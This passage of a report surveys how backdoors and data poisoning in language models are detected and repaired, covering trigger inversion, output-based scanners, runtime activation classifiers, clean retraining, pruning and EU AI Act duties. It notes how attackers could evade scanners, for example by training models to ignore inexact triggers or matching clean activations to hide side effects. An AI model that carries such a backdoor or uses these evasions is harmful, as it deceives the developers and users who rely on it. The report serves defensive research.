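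Weight analysis looks for statistical irregularities in a model's parameters. Developers usually train the detector on models known to be clean or backdoored. The method is fast because it doesn't run the suspect model, but it has worked best on small models and been much less effective on large ones, where a backdoor leaves a relatively faint trace.

Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the more successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. The search can be impractically slow. When the programme tested models that locate objects in pictures, it allowed ten minutes per model, but some existing scanners would have needed 50 hours on average. A team led by Purdue University narrowed the search enough to finish in a few hundred seconds.

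The same team won both of the programme's rounds on large language models with a tool called BAIT, which searches for the backdoor's output instead of its trigger. A model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will often complete it when given the first token, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and looks for continuations to which the model assigns unusually high probability.

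BAIT had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the programme's test. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. But these backdoors were easy to find, because the models had learned their trigger phrases so thoroughly that they often completed a phrase when given only its first word. The organisers later built harder cases, such as a model that answers the question correctly and then drifts into an advertisement for an invented product.

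Detectors also performed worse on weaker backdoors. The official round included only backdoors with an attack success rate above 95%. The test teams then tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose backdoors fell below that level, and in the worst case performance dropped to roughly that of guessing. Twelve models are too few to show how often detectors fail this way. In an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker backdoors lowered the typical ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

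Reese and colleagues also found that detectors tended to overfit to the models they were trained on. Many still worked on models with a different architecture, but not on models trained with a different learning rate or number of training passes. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining those from one team. The report lists models with more than seven billion parameters, reasoning models and agents among the areas the programme left largely unexplored.

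### Newer scanners for language models

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, presented a scanner from Microsoft that exploits a model's memory of its poisoned examples. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples, especially poisoned ones.
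2. It looks for strings of characters that recur in these outputs.
3. It tests pieces of those strings as possible triggers and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. In simplified form, it is

L = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*B*,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights. *A* is how much the model draws on the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt, *H* is how unpredictable its output is, and *B* is how likely its normal reply remains. A real trigger tends to make all three low, because the model processes it almost separately from the prompt and switches to a narrow range of unusual outputs.

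The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that produced a fixed sentence when triggered and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters. All the backdoors came from fine-tuning and had fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves.

Testing the scanner on 13 clean models can't establish that its false alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Even a rate of 1% would matter on a large model-sharing site. Suppose 100 of the site's 100,000 models have backdoors and the scanner catches 88 of them. It would also flag about 999 clean models, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct.

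The scanner can work without recovering the exact trigger, because many of the models also responded to fragments of it. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of security flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could remove this advantage by training a model to ignore inexact triggers.

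The scanner is designed to work without information about what the backdoor does. The search meets that aim, but step 4 used a different test for each kind of backdoor. It measured how similar the replies were for fixed-sentence backdoors and counted security flaws for code backdoors. A company scanning for an unknown behaviour would need a range of such tests.

Backdoors triggered by a subject are harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter would reveal it in freely generated text. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This result challenges the idea behind Microsoft's scanner, but the test used one sampling setting and short outputs, so it doesn't measure how the full scanner would perform.

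Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT on their fixed-sentence models. It detected between 43% and 92% of the backdoors in three model families, and failed to finish within 24 hours on a fourth. Microsoft's scanner did better in every family, though its designers ran the comparison. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that BAIT also missed poisoned code models and flagged clean ones, because code is so regular that a model may confidently complete a harmless line. The paper adds that trigger inversion can't work when the poisoning has no trigger, which rules it out for sabotage.

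### Searching when the auditor knows what to fear

An auditor may know which behaviour to look for but not what triggers it. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters each, to test this situation. The auditor has the model's parameters but no training data and no clean copy to compare it with.

The simplest method was a token look-up, which adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to a set of prompts and ranks them by how often the unwanted behaviour appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had put the trigger on the list of candidates. A real auditor could try every individual token but not every phrase, and this method can't find a backdoor triggered by a topic.

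Some of the successes mean little. In one model that classified requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens also produced the wrong label, so a token's ranking first was no evidence that it was a trigger. More sophisticated searches, which use gradients to build a string piece by piece, found general jailbreaks but never the planted trigger.

Hughes and colleagues could partly separate planted triggers from other strings that produced the same behaviour by measuring how strongly each candidate suppressed the connection between the input and the parameters that control the behaviour. Planted triggers suppressed this connection more than most of the other strings did, so the check removed most of the false leads.

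They also noticed that some backdoored models scored up to 10 percentage points higher or lower than a clean version on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Scores on other benchmarks hardly changed. The finding is difficult to use because their auditor doesn't have a clean model with the same fine-tuning for comparison.

An attacker can try to reduce such side effects by training the model to match its original activations and outputs on clean prompts. Hughes and colleagues found that this roughly doubled the computing power required, greatly weakened backdoors that remove refusals, and ruined every 8-billion-parameter model they tried it on. Backdoors that made answers negative in tone still worked in most of the smaller models.

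### Checking prompts as they arrive

An operator who can't find a backdoor in advance can watch for it to activate. As part of TrojAI, researchers trained simple classifiers on the activations of 40 backdoored language models to tell triggered prompts from ordinary ones. The median ROC-AUC was 0.993. The classifiers did best when the unwanted text came immediately after the trigger (0.998 on average) and less well when it could appear anywhere later (0.865). The researchers needed examples containing the trigger to train the classifiers, and an operator normally won't have such examples.

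*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a detector that avoids this by using only clean prompts to set its alarm threshold. It is designed for diffusion language models, which fill in missing words across a passage instead of writing from left to right. The researchers aimed for false alarms on 5% of clean prompts. At that rate, the detector would raise about 50,000 false alarms a day on an assistant that receives a million clean prompts. That may be acceptable if an alarm only sends the prompt to another model, but not if it blocks the user.

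### Repair by further clean training

The easiest repair is to keep training the model on clean data, since the backdoor may fade. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia, using three mixtures of poisoned and clean data to install the language-switching backdoor. Once the backdoor worked almost every time, they trained each model on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps.

Attack success fell slowly in all three cases but at different speeds. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first, yet was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. A developer therefore can't reliably predict from the early decline when a backdoor will be gone. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor more durable.

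They describe the evidence on later rounds of training as inconclusive. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a gibberish backdoor planted in pretraining survived both instruction tuning and training on people's preferences. But their models had at most 7 billion parameters and all trained on the same amount of text, so the larger ones had less text than is normal for their size. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) reported that backdoors planted by fine-tuning can survive standard safety training, particularly in larger models. The file-path backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining also survived later training, though 250 documents were too few for it.

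Repair is much easier once someone has found the trigger, because the developer can train the model to respond normally to it. One TrojAI team did this with triggers it had recovered from older language models, and reduced attack success from 98.7% to 5.8%. Testing only the recovered trigger could give false reassurance, so a tester should try variations too. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger also activated backdoors.

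### Repair by pruning

Pruning removes parts of a model or sets some of its parameters to zero. It can remove a backdoor if the backdoor depends on a small part of the model that ordinary tasks hardly use. Hughes and colleagues tested this by removing half of various components from their models. The table shows average results for backdoors that stop a model from refusing harmful requests, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

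| What the researchers removed | Attack success rate | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 21% | about 58% |
| Half of the attention heads, which relate tokens to one another | about 10% | 43–45% |
| Half of the MLP layers, which process each token separately | about 7% | 43–45% |
| Half of the individual parameters across the model | about 2% | about 30% |

Pruning weakened the backdoors more than it weakened general knowledge, but it also cut the MMLU score by a quarter, which is too large a loss to count as a repair. The starting rate was only 21%, so many of these backdoors had never worked well.

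Pruning was even less useful against backdoors that made answers negative in tone. Removing half of the components reduced attack success from 46% to about 26%, but the MMLU score fell from 58% to about 44%. Removing 90% raised attack success to between 61% and 81% and lowered MMLU to the level of guessing. A model this damaged is useless, and the program that classified tone may have mislabeled its broken text as negative.

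More selective removal might do less harm if the developer removes the right part. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched language when triggered. It found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but some of them did not control the switch, while removing certain other features suppressed it. A developer who removes the features that respond most strongly to the trigger could therefore leave the backdoor working.

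Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor completely without harming normal performance remains unsolved. Two of the programme's methods balanced these aims fairly well, but no method could guarantee that none of the backdoor was left. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure whether a repair has worked.

### Retraining from a trusted copy

Retraining is the most dependable repair when the developer knows which data was poisoned. The developer removes that data and retrains from a copy of the model saved before training on it. Retraining without removing the poisoned data would reinstall the backdoor.

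If the poison was in a late fine-tuning set, the developer needs to repeat only the fine-tuning. If it was scattered through pretraining, even copies of the model saved early in training have learned from some of it. If 250 poisoned documents were spread evenly, a copy saved a fifth of the way through would have trained on about 50. That is fewer than the 100 documents that failed to install the gibberish backdoor, so continuing from that copy on cleaned data might be enough. Only retraining from the beginning would remove the doubt, and for a large model that means paying for most of its development twice.

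### The duty in EU law

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires protection against data poisoning for high-risk AI systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate training data or pretrained components. The article doesn't prescribe a detection method or a maximum error rate.

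The duty doesn't apply yet. An amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). These requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety rules.
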